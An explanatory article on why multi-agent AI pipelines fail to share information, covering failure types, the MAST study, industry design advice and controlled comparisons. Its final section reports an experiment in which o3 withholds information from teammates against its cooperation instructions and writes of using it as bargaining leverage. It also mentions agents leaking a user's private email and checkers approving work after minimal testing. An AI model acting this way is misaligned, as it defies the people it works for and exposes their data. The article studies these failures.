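# Information-sharing failures in multi-agent AI systems and tool-using pipelines

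## What counts as an information-sharing failure among AI agents?

An information-sharing failure in a multi-agent AI system is an error that happens because a fact held in one part of the system does not affect a decision elsewhere that depends on it. The agent that found the fact may never pass it on, or the agent making the decision may receive it but not use it. These failures differ from ignorance because the right information was already somewhere in the system. They can occur wherever developers link several language models, such as when one model searches for information and another spends money based on the results.

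### The working parts

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. An agent is a large language model that works toward a goal over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes those steps as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The agent acts by calling tools, which are programs or data sources such as a search engine, a database or a payment service.

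An agent's context window holds everything it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the messages it has received, and the results of its tool calls. The window has a maximum size, and apart from what training has built into the model, nothing outside it influences the agent's next step. Two agents that run on the same model therefore do not share a memory. Developers can start any number of copies, and Reid and colleagues treat each running copy as a distinct entity because each has its own context. A fact that appears only in one copy's window is unavailable to the others.

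In a pipeline, agents and tools form a chain, and each step works on the output of earlier ones. Other systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents (often called subagents) and combines their results. In a handoff, one agent passes a task to the next, along with the information needed for it. Agents can also communicate through shared memory, such as a file or database that several of them read and write.

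Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product with most of these parts. A lead agent draws up a research plan and starts subagents, which search in parallel, each in its own context window, and return condensed findings. Before starting them, the lead agent saves its plan to memory, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the plan could be lost. So even a single agent may need to hand off information to its own later steps.

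How long an agent lasts also matters. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* contrasts subagents, which terminate after returning a result, with longer-lived "teammates" that accumulate context over many assignments. When a subagent terminates, anything it found but left out of its result is lost unless the system keeps a log.

### Why developers divide the work

Developers split work among several agents partly because a model's context is limited and its answers can get worse as irrelevant text builds up. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a support agent that has to look up a customer's order while diagnosing a fault. The lookup returns more than 2,000 tokens of order history, most of it useless for the diagnosis. A separate lookup agent can read the history and pass on the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Using several agents can also improve speed and coverage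 because they can search different places at once. An agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, so developers give each agent a smaller set.

Permissions and ownership also divide work among agents, even when one agent could do the whole job. Reid and colleagues point out that human organisations have long limited each role to the permissions it needs and stopped any one person from both starting and approving a consequential action. The same rules apply to agents. An agent that reads a traveller's diary, for example, does not need the credit card. When an airline, a hotel and an employer each run their own agent, none of them can simply open the others' files.

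Each of these arrangements leaves the agents with different information. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the term information asymmetry for situations in which interacting agents "possess different levels of information bearing on a joint action". Asymmetry need not lead to error. In the support example it is deliberate, because the diagnosing agent works better without the purchase history. But the lookup agent has to choose which 50 tokens to send without seeing the diagnosis. If an adapter that the customer bought two years ago explains the fault, the lookup agent may well omit that purchase.

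How developers divide work among agents affects how many such choices there are. Anthropic advises them to split work only where the contexts are separate, and warns against having one agent write a feature, a second test it and a third review it. The tester then lacks the reasons for the writer's decisions, and each handoff loses a little more information.

Many deployed systems avoid the problem for now. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and reported that in mid-2026 organisations rarely built systems of agents designed to coordinate. The main exception was coding assistants that start worker agents. When a customer-service system routed a query to a specialist agent, it passed on the entire original context, so little information could be lost. This works as long as the context fits within the recipient's input limit and the recipient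 is allowed to see all of it.

The usual human comparison for AI agents sharing information is military command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces. Like an agent, a commander decides using reports that others have selected and shortened while the situation kept changing. Groups of AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle, according to Hammond and colleagues.

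### One fact in a travel-booking pipeline

Suppose that in January a traveller asks an assistant to book a trip to a conference abroad in April. Three agents handle the request. The calendar agent finds the conference dates in the traveller's diary, along with a note that the passport expires on 12 March. The flight-search agent takes the dates and chooses a flight. The payment agent then buys a non-refundable ticket. The passport note should prevent the purchase, or at least prompt an agent to check with the traveller before paying. The note has to be passed on in two handoffs first, and there are six points at which this process can fail.

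The calendar agent may never send it. Its instruction was to supply travel dates, and a passport's expiry is not a travel date.

The flight-search agent may never ask about the passport. Its route crosses a border, and its model's training data certainly included the rule that travellers need a valid passport, yet it proceeds as if the document were in order. Either agent could have prevented this failure, the first by volunteering the date and the second by requesting it. Reid and colleagues give a similar travel example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot forwards an accurate request that lacks the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive who leaves from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. They propose a structured handoff, a form with fixed fields, so that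 an empty field makes the booking agent stop and request the missing detail. This works only for details that the form's designer included, and a form designed for domestic flights would have no field for a passport.

Even if the calendar agent sends the passport's expiry date, the flight-search agent may drop it when summarizing its work for the payment agent as a flight number, a fare and a card to charge. More subtly, a summary may keep a fact but make it seem less important. In the central example of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a reviewing agent flags that a document lacks the security approval it needs before anyone shares it outside the company. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. The paper distinguishes between information that remains available and information that still directs action.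 Similarly, a payment agent's input might include "passport renewal to be sorted out at some point", which mentions the problem but gives the agent no reason to withhold payment.

The recipient may misread the date even if every character of the message arrives intact. If the diary gives the expiry as 03/12, meaning 12 March, and the flight-search agent reads it as 3 December, the passport appears to cover the trip comfortably.

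A fact may arrive correct and complete but have no effect on what the receiving agent does. For example, the payment agent has both "passport expires 12 March" and "departure 14 April" in its context window but still buys the ticket.

The fact may also be out of date. The traveller renewed the passport in December, but the confirmation went to an inbox that none of the three agents reads. The old note is still in the diary, so all three agents now pass it on accurately, and the pipeline refuses a trip that the traveller is free to make. This case is awkward because news of the renewal never reached the agents, and better sharing among them would only spread the old date more reliably.

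### Six types of failure

The same six points recur in systems that have nothing to do with travel.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | An agent does not send information that another agent needs and is entitled to have. | A coding agent finds a security flaw in a library and reports only that its own task is complete. |
| Failure to ask | An agent lacks a fact that it needs and could request, and proceeds on a guess. | An ordering agent has no address for a new office and ships to the old one. |
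| Loss in the handoff | A message or summary leaves out a needed fact from the material it condenses, or strips the fact of its force. | A summary of a contract keeps the price and omits the deadline for cancelling. |
| Misreading | The recipient takes information in a different sense from the sender's. | A warehouse agent treats a quantity in boxes as a quantity in single items. |
| Non-use | The recipient has the information in its context window and acts as though it did not. | A database reports that an account is closed, and the agent sends the payment anyway. |
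| Stale data | An agent acts on information that was true at the time of reading or recording and no longer is. | An agent sells a seat from a list it read an hour ago, after another agent has sold the same seat. |

"Withholding" and "non-use" describe what happens to a piece of text and imply no motive. Reid and colleagues give the same caution about words like "planning" and "negotiating", which they use for patterns of behaviour without claiming understanding or intent. The line between withholding and loss is also less clear than it looks in the table. When the flight-search agent's summary omits the passport, an observer could fairly call it either. The distinction is useful mainly because the repairs differ. An instruction to report certain kinds of fact addresses withholding, while a longer or better-designed message addresses loss.

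*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) offers another classification, based on three requirements for communication to work. Selection means that the sender can identify and transmit the relevant evidence; sufficiency means that the form of the message preserves what the decision needs; utilisation means that the recipient uses the message correctly. Withholding and failure to ask are, roughly, failures of selection, and loss in the handoff is often a failure of sufficiency. Misreading and non-use are failures of utilisation. Stale data has no obvious place in the scheme, since Chu and Shen's tasks keep the evidence fixed throughout.

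*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) gives more detail on what can happen after an agent asks a question. The agent may get no answer, or a wrong or irrelevant one, so a habit of asking solves only part of the problem. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) study records of failed debates between agents and include a broader range of failures. Their categories include ignored tool results and ignored corrections, which are cases of non-use, but also groups that settle on an answer too early. They allow several labels for one failed run. That seems right for the passport example too, because a single wasted ticket can result from a sender that said nothing, a recipient that did not ask and a summary that was too short.

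Fabrication is a different fault when no part of the system held the correct information, because there was nothing to share. Reid and colleagues do include a sender that outputs incorrect information among their communication failures, and such output does cause damage downstream. If another agent or tool held contrary evidence, the case belongs in the table, because no agent requested that evidence or acted on it.

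### Bad reasoning and justified refusal

The agents can buy a useless ticket even when no information went missing. The payment agent might have had every relevant fact and wrongly concluded that a passport need only be valid on the day of purchase. To distinguish such errors from communication failures, Chu and Shen use a control called the full-information reader, in which the same model receives all the private evidence at once, without teammates. If it still gets the answer wrong, better communication alone would not have fixed the team's answer. If it succeeds where the team failed, the fault lies somewhere in the exchange. They also compare both results with the best prediction that the evidence allows, which they can calculate exactly because they construct the tasks themselves.

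The test is harder to run outside the laboratory. The combined evidence may not fit into one context window, or the permissions that split the work may not allow anyone to assemble it. Long contexts can also degrade a model's answers, so a model given all the evidence may fail because of the volume, and that failure may be mistaken for poor reasoning.

A justified refusal to disclose can also look like withholding. Suppose the traveller's diary also contains a hospital appointment. The search agent needs only the fact that the traveller is not free on Tuesday to choose a flight, so the calendar agent would be right to refuse a request for the reason. The definition of withholding includes the words "entitled to have" to exclude such cases. Hammond and colleagues note that where agents act for parties with different interests, information is an asset that each side has reason to protect. An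 airline's agent that doesn't disclose the lowest fare it would accept is doing its job. Reid and colleagues call the opposite error context leakage, where data processed for one party appears in another's context. A calendar agent under orders to share everything would never withhold the passport date, but it would also send the hospital appointment to the airline.

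## How often do these failures occur, and when is one agent better than several?

A research group at the University of California, Berkeley, counted failures in a large collection of multi-agent runs. About 15% of the failures involved information that agents lost, ignored, withheld or never asked for, and withholding alone made up less than 1%. The count probably misses some information failures, especially silent ones. It also covers only multi-agent systems, so it cannot show whether a single agent would have done better. Other studies test this by running one agent and several agents on the same tasks.

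### The Berkeley count

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces, each the full log of one run, from seven open-source systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. HyperAgent also works on software, AG2 mostly solved mathematics problems, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs one specialist agent for each of several services, such as email or a music player. Most runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rest used GPT-4, GPT-4o mini or one of two open coding models. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

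Between 41% and 86.7% of tasks failed, depending on the system. The systems ran on different benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), so these rates can't be used to rank them. Some tasks were deliberately fairly easy, such as writing a program that plays tic-tac-toe or sudoku.

To find out what had gone wrong, six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of expected failures and kept reading until new traces stopped yielding new kinds. The result is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, with 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. The group measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

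κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the proportion of labels on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The annotators reached 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, although by then they had talked through their earlier disagreements. On two systems that had played no part in writing the definitions, they reached 0.79.

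People annotated only 210 of the runs. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the rest alone, using the definitions and some examples. On held-out traces, its agreement with human labels was 0.77, measured by kappa. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked about 83% of the failures it reported.

Five of the 14 types concern information itself. The percentages come from the third version of the paper, and older figures still circulate.

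| Type in MAST | Share of recorded failures | Closest type in the passport example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to ask for clarification | 6.80% | Failure to ask |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.80% | Loss in the handoff |
| Conversation reset | 2.20% | Loss in the handoff |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.90% | Non-use |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | Withholding |
| Total | 14.55% | |

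The shares of all 14 types add up to 100%, so they are proportions of the recorded failures, not of the runs. One run can contain several failures, so withholding's 0.85% share does not mean that it affected 0.85% of runs.

The total is less than half of the 32.3% that the paper reports for inter-agent misalignment, which it describes as a breakdown in the flow of information. Four of the five types belong to that group and make up 11.75 points of it, while the fifth, lost history, counts as a system design failure. The rest of the group consists of mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action (13.2%) and agents drifting away from the task (7.4%). An agent working alone can fail in either of these ways, so the 32.3% is a poor estimate of how often agents fail to share information.

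The 14.55% is also uncertain. It may be too low, because MAST has no type for misread or stale data, and because some agents may repeat a step when the record of its completion never reached them. Step repetition is the most common type, at 15.7%. Some of the advice that agents ignored may have been bad, which would make the figure too high.

The mix of systems also affects the shares. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures when both ran on GPT-4o with the same programming tasks. A collection with more ChatDev runs would have produced different percentages, and one built on 2026 models might have too.

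Cemri and colleagues blame system design for many of the failures. They rewrote ChatDev's role specifications so that the chief-executive agent had the final say, and its success rate rose by 9.4% with the same model and user requests. Adding a check of the finished program against the original objective produced a gain of 15.6%. They expect communication failures to be harder to repair. The agents in their traces already shared a framework and wrote to each other in ordinary language, so a standard message format would not have helped much. They attribute these failures to senders not working out what the recipients needed to know.

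### Why withholding hardly appears

Withholding is harder to spot in a log than a wrong assumption, because an agent acts on its wrong assumptions. To identify withholding, an annotator has to notice that one agent had a fact, realise that another needed it, and confirm that no message contained it. This is difficult when reading 15,000 lines, both for people and for o1.

In the paper's own example of withholding, from an AppWorld run, a phone agent knew the username format a service required but did not tell the supervisor, and the supervisor did not ask. The login failed repeatedly, which gave the annotators a reason to look for a missing fact. In the passport pipeline, by contrast, every step in the log would look normal. The AppWorld case could also count as a failure to ask, a label eight times as common as withholding. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can look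 the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its context.

o1's overall accuracy of 94% is weak evidence that it labels withholding correctly, because the label is so rare that an annotator that never used it would still be right about withholding in the great majority of traces.

It is also possible that withholding really was rare, because most of these tasks gave the agents little to withhold. Agents that solve a mathematics problem together all start from the same problem statement. AppWorld is the clearest exception, since the supervisor holds the user's passwords and each specialist holds the documentation for its own service. Withholding could be rare when agents start with the same information and still be common when each has private information. Experiments that divide the facts among the agents in advance can measure this difference directly.

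### Two companies' advice in June 2025

On 12 June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against multi-agent designs in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Yan gives a hypothetical example in which an orchestrator has to produce a copy of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

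Copying the user's request to both subagents can still leave out context they need. In a real product, the orchestrator has usually exchanged several messages with the user and called some tools before it divides the task, and any detail of that history may change what the request means. Yan therefore recommends giving each agent the full trace of what came before.

Even then, two subagents working at the same time cannot see each other's work, and may draw the bird and the background in clashing styles. Yan's explanation is that "actions carry implicit decisions". Neither subagent withholds information, because each decides on a style only as it draws and has no decision to send before then. Doing the work in sequence would prevent the clash, but more complete handoffs would not.

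Yan therefore prefers a single agent that does everything in order. For tasks too long for one context window, he suggests adding a second model that condenses the history into key events and decisions, though he admits this is hard to get right. This brings back part of the problem, because the condensing model can omit a passport date as easily as a subagent can. Yan bases his argument on an invented example and Cognition's experience, and gives no measurements.

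The next day, Anthropic published its account of the research system in which a lead agent directs parallel searches. On an internal set of research tasks, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided up the search and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

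The group also used far more computation. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so the group uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore includes the effect of extra computation as well as any benefit from dividing the work.

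Anthropic also reported communication failures in its own system. When the lead agent gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both searched for current supply chains. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, and agents distracted one another with constant updates. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and limits on its task.

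The two posts disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic also considered most coding tasks a poor fit for multiple agents, because the parts depend on each other and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan approved of the subagents in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which then mostly answered questions and did not write code alongside the main agent. Two agents that both write code can produce parts that do not work together. If they only read, the worst they can do is duplicate work or return conflicting answers, which the main agent can still sort out before changing anything.

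### A controlled comparison

A fair comparison of one agent with several gives both the same tools, instructions and budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested five designs, a single agent and four kinds of team, on six benchmarks. One older model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

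The teams differ in who can communicate with whom. Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, the agents exchange messages only with an orchestrator. In a decentralized team, all the agents exchange messages with each other over several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents also exchange some messages directly.

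| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
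| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are percentages of the single agent's score, so +80.8% in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Over all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, because large gains and large losses nearly cancelled out.

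Kim and colleagues use the traces to explain the extremes. In a financial task, one agent can read the news and regulatory reports, a second can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations, without waiting for each other. Crafting a stone wall in Minecraft takes a single agent three short steps. The centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages used tokens the team needed for planning.

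Members of the independent teams never exchange messages, so their results give some idea of how much communication helps. In financial analysis, these teams still did 57% better than a single agent, so dividing the work accounted for much of the benefit. On web search, they did 35% worse than a single agent, while decentralized teams did 9.2% better. The messages, or the cross-checking that came with them, probably explain that difference.

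The study also offers a rule of thumb: extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In the fitted equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect falls to zero at P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. The second coefficient is fairly secure (p = 0.004). The first is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could lie well above or below 45%. The benchmarks do not follow the rule closely either. Terminal-Bench falls below the threshold, yet centralized teams did much worse on it. Workbench lies above it, yet decentralized teams gained 5.6%.

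The direction of the effect is easier to believe than the exact threshold, because a stronger agent leaves less for a team to improve while the coordination overhead remains. If that holds for newer models, a team will be harder to justify on any given task as models improve, although developers may then move to harder tasks where a single agent again falls short.

Kim and colleagues estimate error amplification from the tokens in each trace, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figures are 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized, with a single agent at 1. Independent agents did not give 17 times as many wrong answers, and failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so the failure rate rose from 53.4% to 63.0%,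 a factor of 1.18. Kim and colleagues credit the orchestrator with catching mistakes before they spread. That is plausible, but amplification did not predict success once their equation accounted for the other measures of coordination (p = 0.658).

The results have other limitations. Teams and single agents had the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in their budgets, but the paper reports that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, so a loss of 3% on SWE-bench Verified is close to no difference. The fitted equation accounts for about 37% of the variation in combinations left out of the fit. It picked the best design for 87% of those combinations, but they came from the same six benchmarks, so it is likely to be less accurate on other kinds of tasks.

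The teams were also small, with four agents at most. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks at larger groups that build applications. Token use per agent fell as the group grew to about eight, then rose as coordination took up more of the work, while the group's total use kept climbing. These figures measure token use, so they don't show that a group of eight produces the best application.

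### Changes of position in 2026

Anthropic had become more cautious about multi-agent systems by January 2026. Its *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* describes development teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then found that a single agent with better instructions did equally well. In Anthropic's own tests, several agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic now presents thoroughness, rather than speed, as the main benefit of parallel agents, because the extra computation often makes the whole job slower.

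Some of the original reasons for dividing work have also weakened. A single agent can now work for longer by condensing its own history, and it can look up tools when it needs them instead of keeping every description in its context. Anthropic still recommends a separate agent for checking finished work, since a tester can run a program without knowing how it was written. The most common failure in this setup is that the checking agent approves the work after running only one or two tests and seeing them pass. In April, Anthropic advised developers who had decided to use several agents to start with the simplest form of coordination.

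By contrast, Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that several agents now work well together in Cognition's products, provided that only one of them makes changes. One agent, Devin, writes code and a second reviews it, finding an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, although ten months earlier Yan had advised sharing everything. He argues that a reviewer with an empty context is not distracted by a long history and can question instructions that Devin accepted, including a user's request for something insecure. Devin then has to filter the reviewer's findings, because only Devin has the user's request in its context. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and they do not show how much of the benefit comes from the empty context.

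So the two companies ended up giving similar advice, though they started from opposite positions. Several agents can search, read and check, but one agent should usually do the writing. Anthropic makes an exception for components with a fixed interface between them, such as the front end and back end of a website, which two agents can write in parallel.

In a less successful experiment at Cognition, a small, cheap model did the work and could consult a stronger one when it got stuck. The small model, SWE-1.5, was poor at recognising when it needed help and at choosing what to ask. Cognition got better results by sending the stronger model the entire context with a broad question. If the small model had never opened an important file, the stronger one tended to speculate about its contents instead of telling the small model to read it. The arrangement worked well only when both models were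 among the strongest available.

In 2025 Yan expected agents to become good at communicating with each other more or less automatically as they got better at communicating with people. Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models alone would be enough. Cognition's experience partly supports both views. Yan finds newer models much better at condensing their context for a collaborator, but he still describes the unsolved problems as "all communication problems". When one Devin manages several others, it tends to act as if they have the same context it does. By default, an agent that discovers something important to the others does not tell them, which Yan attributes to training that never required it.

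## Do AI agents withhold information from one another?

Some AI agents withhold information from one another, even when they lose nothing by sharing it and their instructions tell them to help the group. In the most direct experiment, OpenAI's o3 answered only about 60% of its teammates' requests and often wrote about using its information to bargain. The evidence that the other models in that experiment withheld information is weaker, and in at least one case the problem looks more like trouble keeping up with requests. Agents also share information they should keep private, and some have given the private email of the person they worked for to a stranger who asked for it.

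### An experiment in which sharing costs nothing

Withholding was rare in the Berkeley count, where most agents had little to withhold. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) divided the information among the agents in advance. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. Each starts with about ten of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task needs four pieces picked at random from the 100. The chance that an agent's own ten pieces cover a new task is about 1 in 19,000, so at the start it nearly always needs information from the others.

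A public directory lists who holds each piece of information. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, without limit or cost. It keeps a copy of any piece it sends. It can also send a false value, in which case the recipient loses half the revenue from any task that uses it and the sender loses nothing.

Each submitted task earns $10,000, so agent *i* receives

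Rᵢ = $10,000 × (number of tasks that agent *i* submits),

and the group's revenue W is the sum of all ten. Nothing that an agent sends appears in its own Rᵢ. If it answers a request, a teammate may finish a task and W rises by $10,000, while Rᵢ stays where it was. In the classic prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by refusing to cooperate. Here, refusing earns nothing, and the instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the system's overall revenue. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the instruction–utility gap: the instructions favour sharing and the agent's own payoff is indifferent to it.

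The best policy is simple. An agent should request every piece it lacks, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it can. It requests pieces in one round and, once the holders have sent them, submits both tasks in the next. Because it lists all its actions for a turn at once, it cannot request pieces for the two replacement tasks until the round after that. Two rounds therefore yield two tasks per agent, which gives a ceiling of

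10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 rounds ÷ 2) = 200 tasks.

A scripted version of this policy completed 204 on average. The average slightly exceeded 200 because copies spread during the run, so agents more often held what a new task required.

### Results for eight models

Yadav and colleagues ran each model five times, then repeated the experiment with half of the exchange automated. In one condition, software requests every missing piece from the listed holders each round. The agents no longer have to ask, so this is meant to isolate cooperation. In the other, software truthfully answers every request, which is meant to isolate competence at asking and submitting. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the scripted policy's 204.

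| Model | Baseline | Requests answered at baseline | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 94.6% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 45.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
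| o3 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 77.0% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The response rate can exceed 100% because it includes pieces that agents sent without a request.

The OpenAI models o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini all exceeded 90% of the ceiling when software answered requests, so they can ask for pieces of information and submit tasks. All three fell below 20% when software made the requests and the models had to answer. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withhold information. Gemini 2.5 Flash teams, by contrast, failed to ask for information. They did well when software made the requests and badly when they had to make their own.

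The paper's title refers to o3, which did far worse than the smaller o3-mini. Across all eight models, tasks completed had a correlation of 0.16 with general ability, as measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the results show that a strong model can do badly at this game, but not whether stronger models tend to cooperate less.

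### What the agents wrote about their choices

Each turn, the agents also explained their strategy in a note that teammates could not see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases such as "withhold", "bargaining chip" and "secure what I need first". Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5 mini's and 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. The figure was 0.3% or less for each of the other five models. o3 also used market terms such as "leverage" and "trade" about 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with about once for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

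These notes are imperfect evidence of why an agent acted as it did. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may be rationalisations. The prompt's template also places the note after the list of actions, so a model that follows it explains choices it has already written down. Still, o3 would probably not have written so much about bargaining if it had overlooked the requests.

Yadav and colleagues describe the bargaining as spontaneous because the game has no market, but the prompt gave some encouragement. It shows every agent's revenue in dollars, describes sending as a way to "transfer" information, and doesn't specify that the sender keeps a copy. In one note, o3 proposes waiting for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which makes most sense if it assumed that sending a piece meant losing it. The directory continues to list the sender as a holder, so an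 attentive agent could have learned otherwise, but some of o3's withholding may have come from misunderstanding the rules.

Bargaining can also sustain itself, because once teammates respond only to offers, an agent that has given everything away has nothing to trade. The appendix reproduces an agent's context from the middle of a run, which is full of offers to swap one piece of information for another. The payoff formula doesn't penalize sending information, but giving it away may still lower an agent's payoff over 20 rounds with teammates who bargain.

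### Three remedies

The first remedy spelled out the best policy in the prompt, telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit when ready. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information shared, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid the other agents' revenues. The table shows the change in completed tasks from each model's baseline.

| Model | Explicit instructions | Reward for sharing | Hidden revenues |
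|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |

The $1,000 reward nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Yadav and colleagues take this as confirmation that o3 knew how to cooperate but lacked a reason to. However, its response rate rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%. The share of ready tasks that it submitted rose much more, from 44.6% to 77.4%, which accounts for about half of the gain in output. The reward paid nothing extra for submitting, so it must have affected o3's behaviour more broadly. The models aren't trained during the experiment, so the reward is only text in the prompt,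 and it may have worked mainly as a hint that the designers wanted agents to share.

The remedies also don't separate unwilling models from incapable ones. GPT-5 mini, one of the three supposed withholders, gained more from explicit instructions than from the reward, which is not very surprising because those instructions tell agents to send what others request. The effect of hiding revenues is even harder to interpret, because the experimenters also removed public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes in that condition. Any improvement might therefore have come from a shorter prompt. GPT-4.1 mini improved by 113.6%, from 12 tasks to 25, but remained far below the ceiling.

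An easy step for developers is to write the sharing policy into the prompt. Explicit instructions raised every model's average, though only very slightly for the best models.

### Withholding or too many requests?

Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall under automatic requests to agents that withhold, delay or alter information. The results for o3-mini do not fit this explanation well. The model answered 94.6% of requests at baseline, but its teams reached only 17.2% of the ceiling when software sent the requests, and there is no obvious reason why automatic requests would make it stop sharing.

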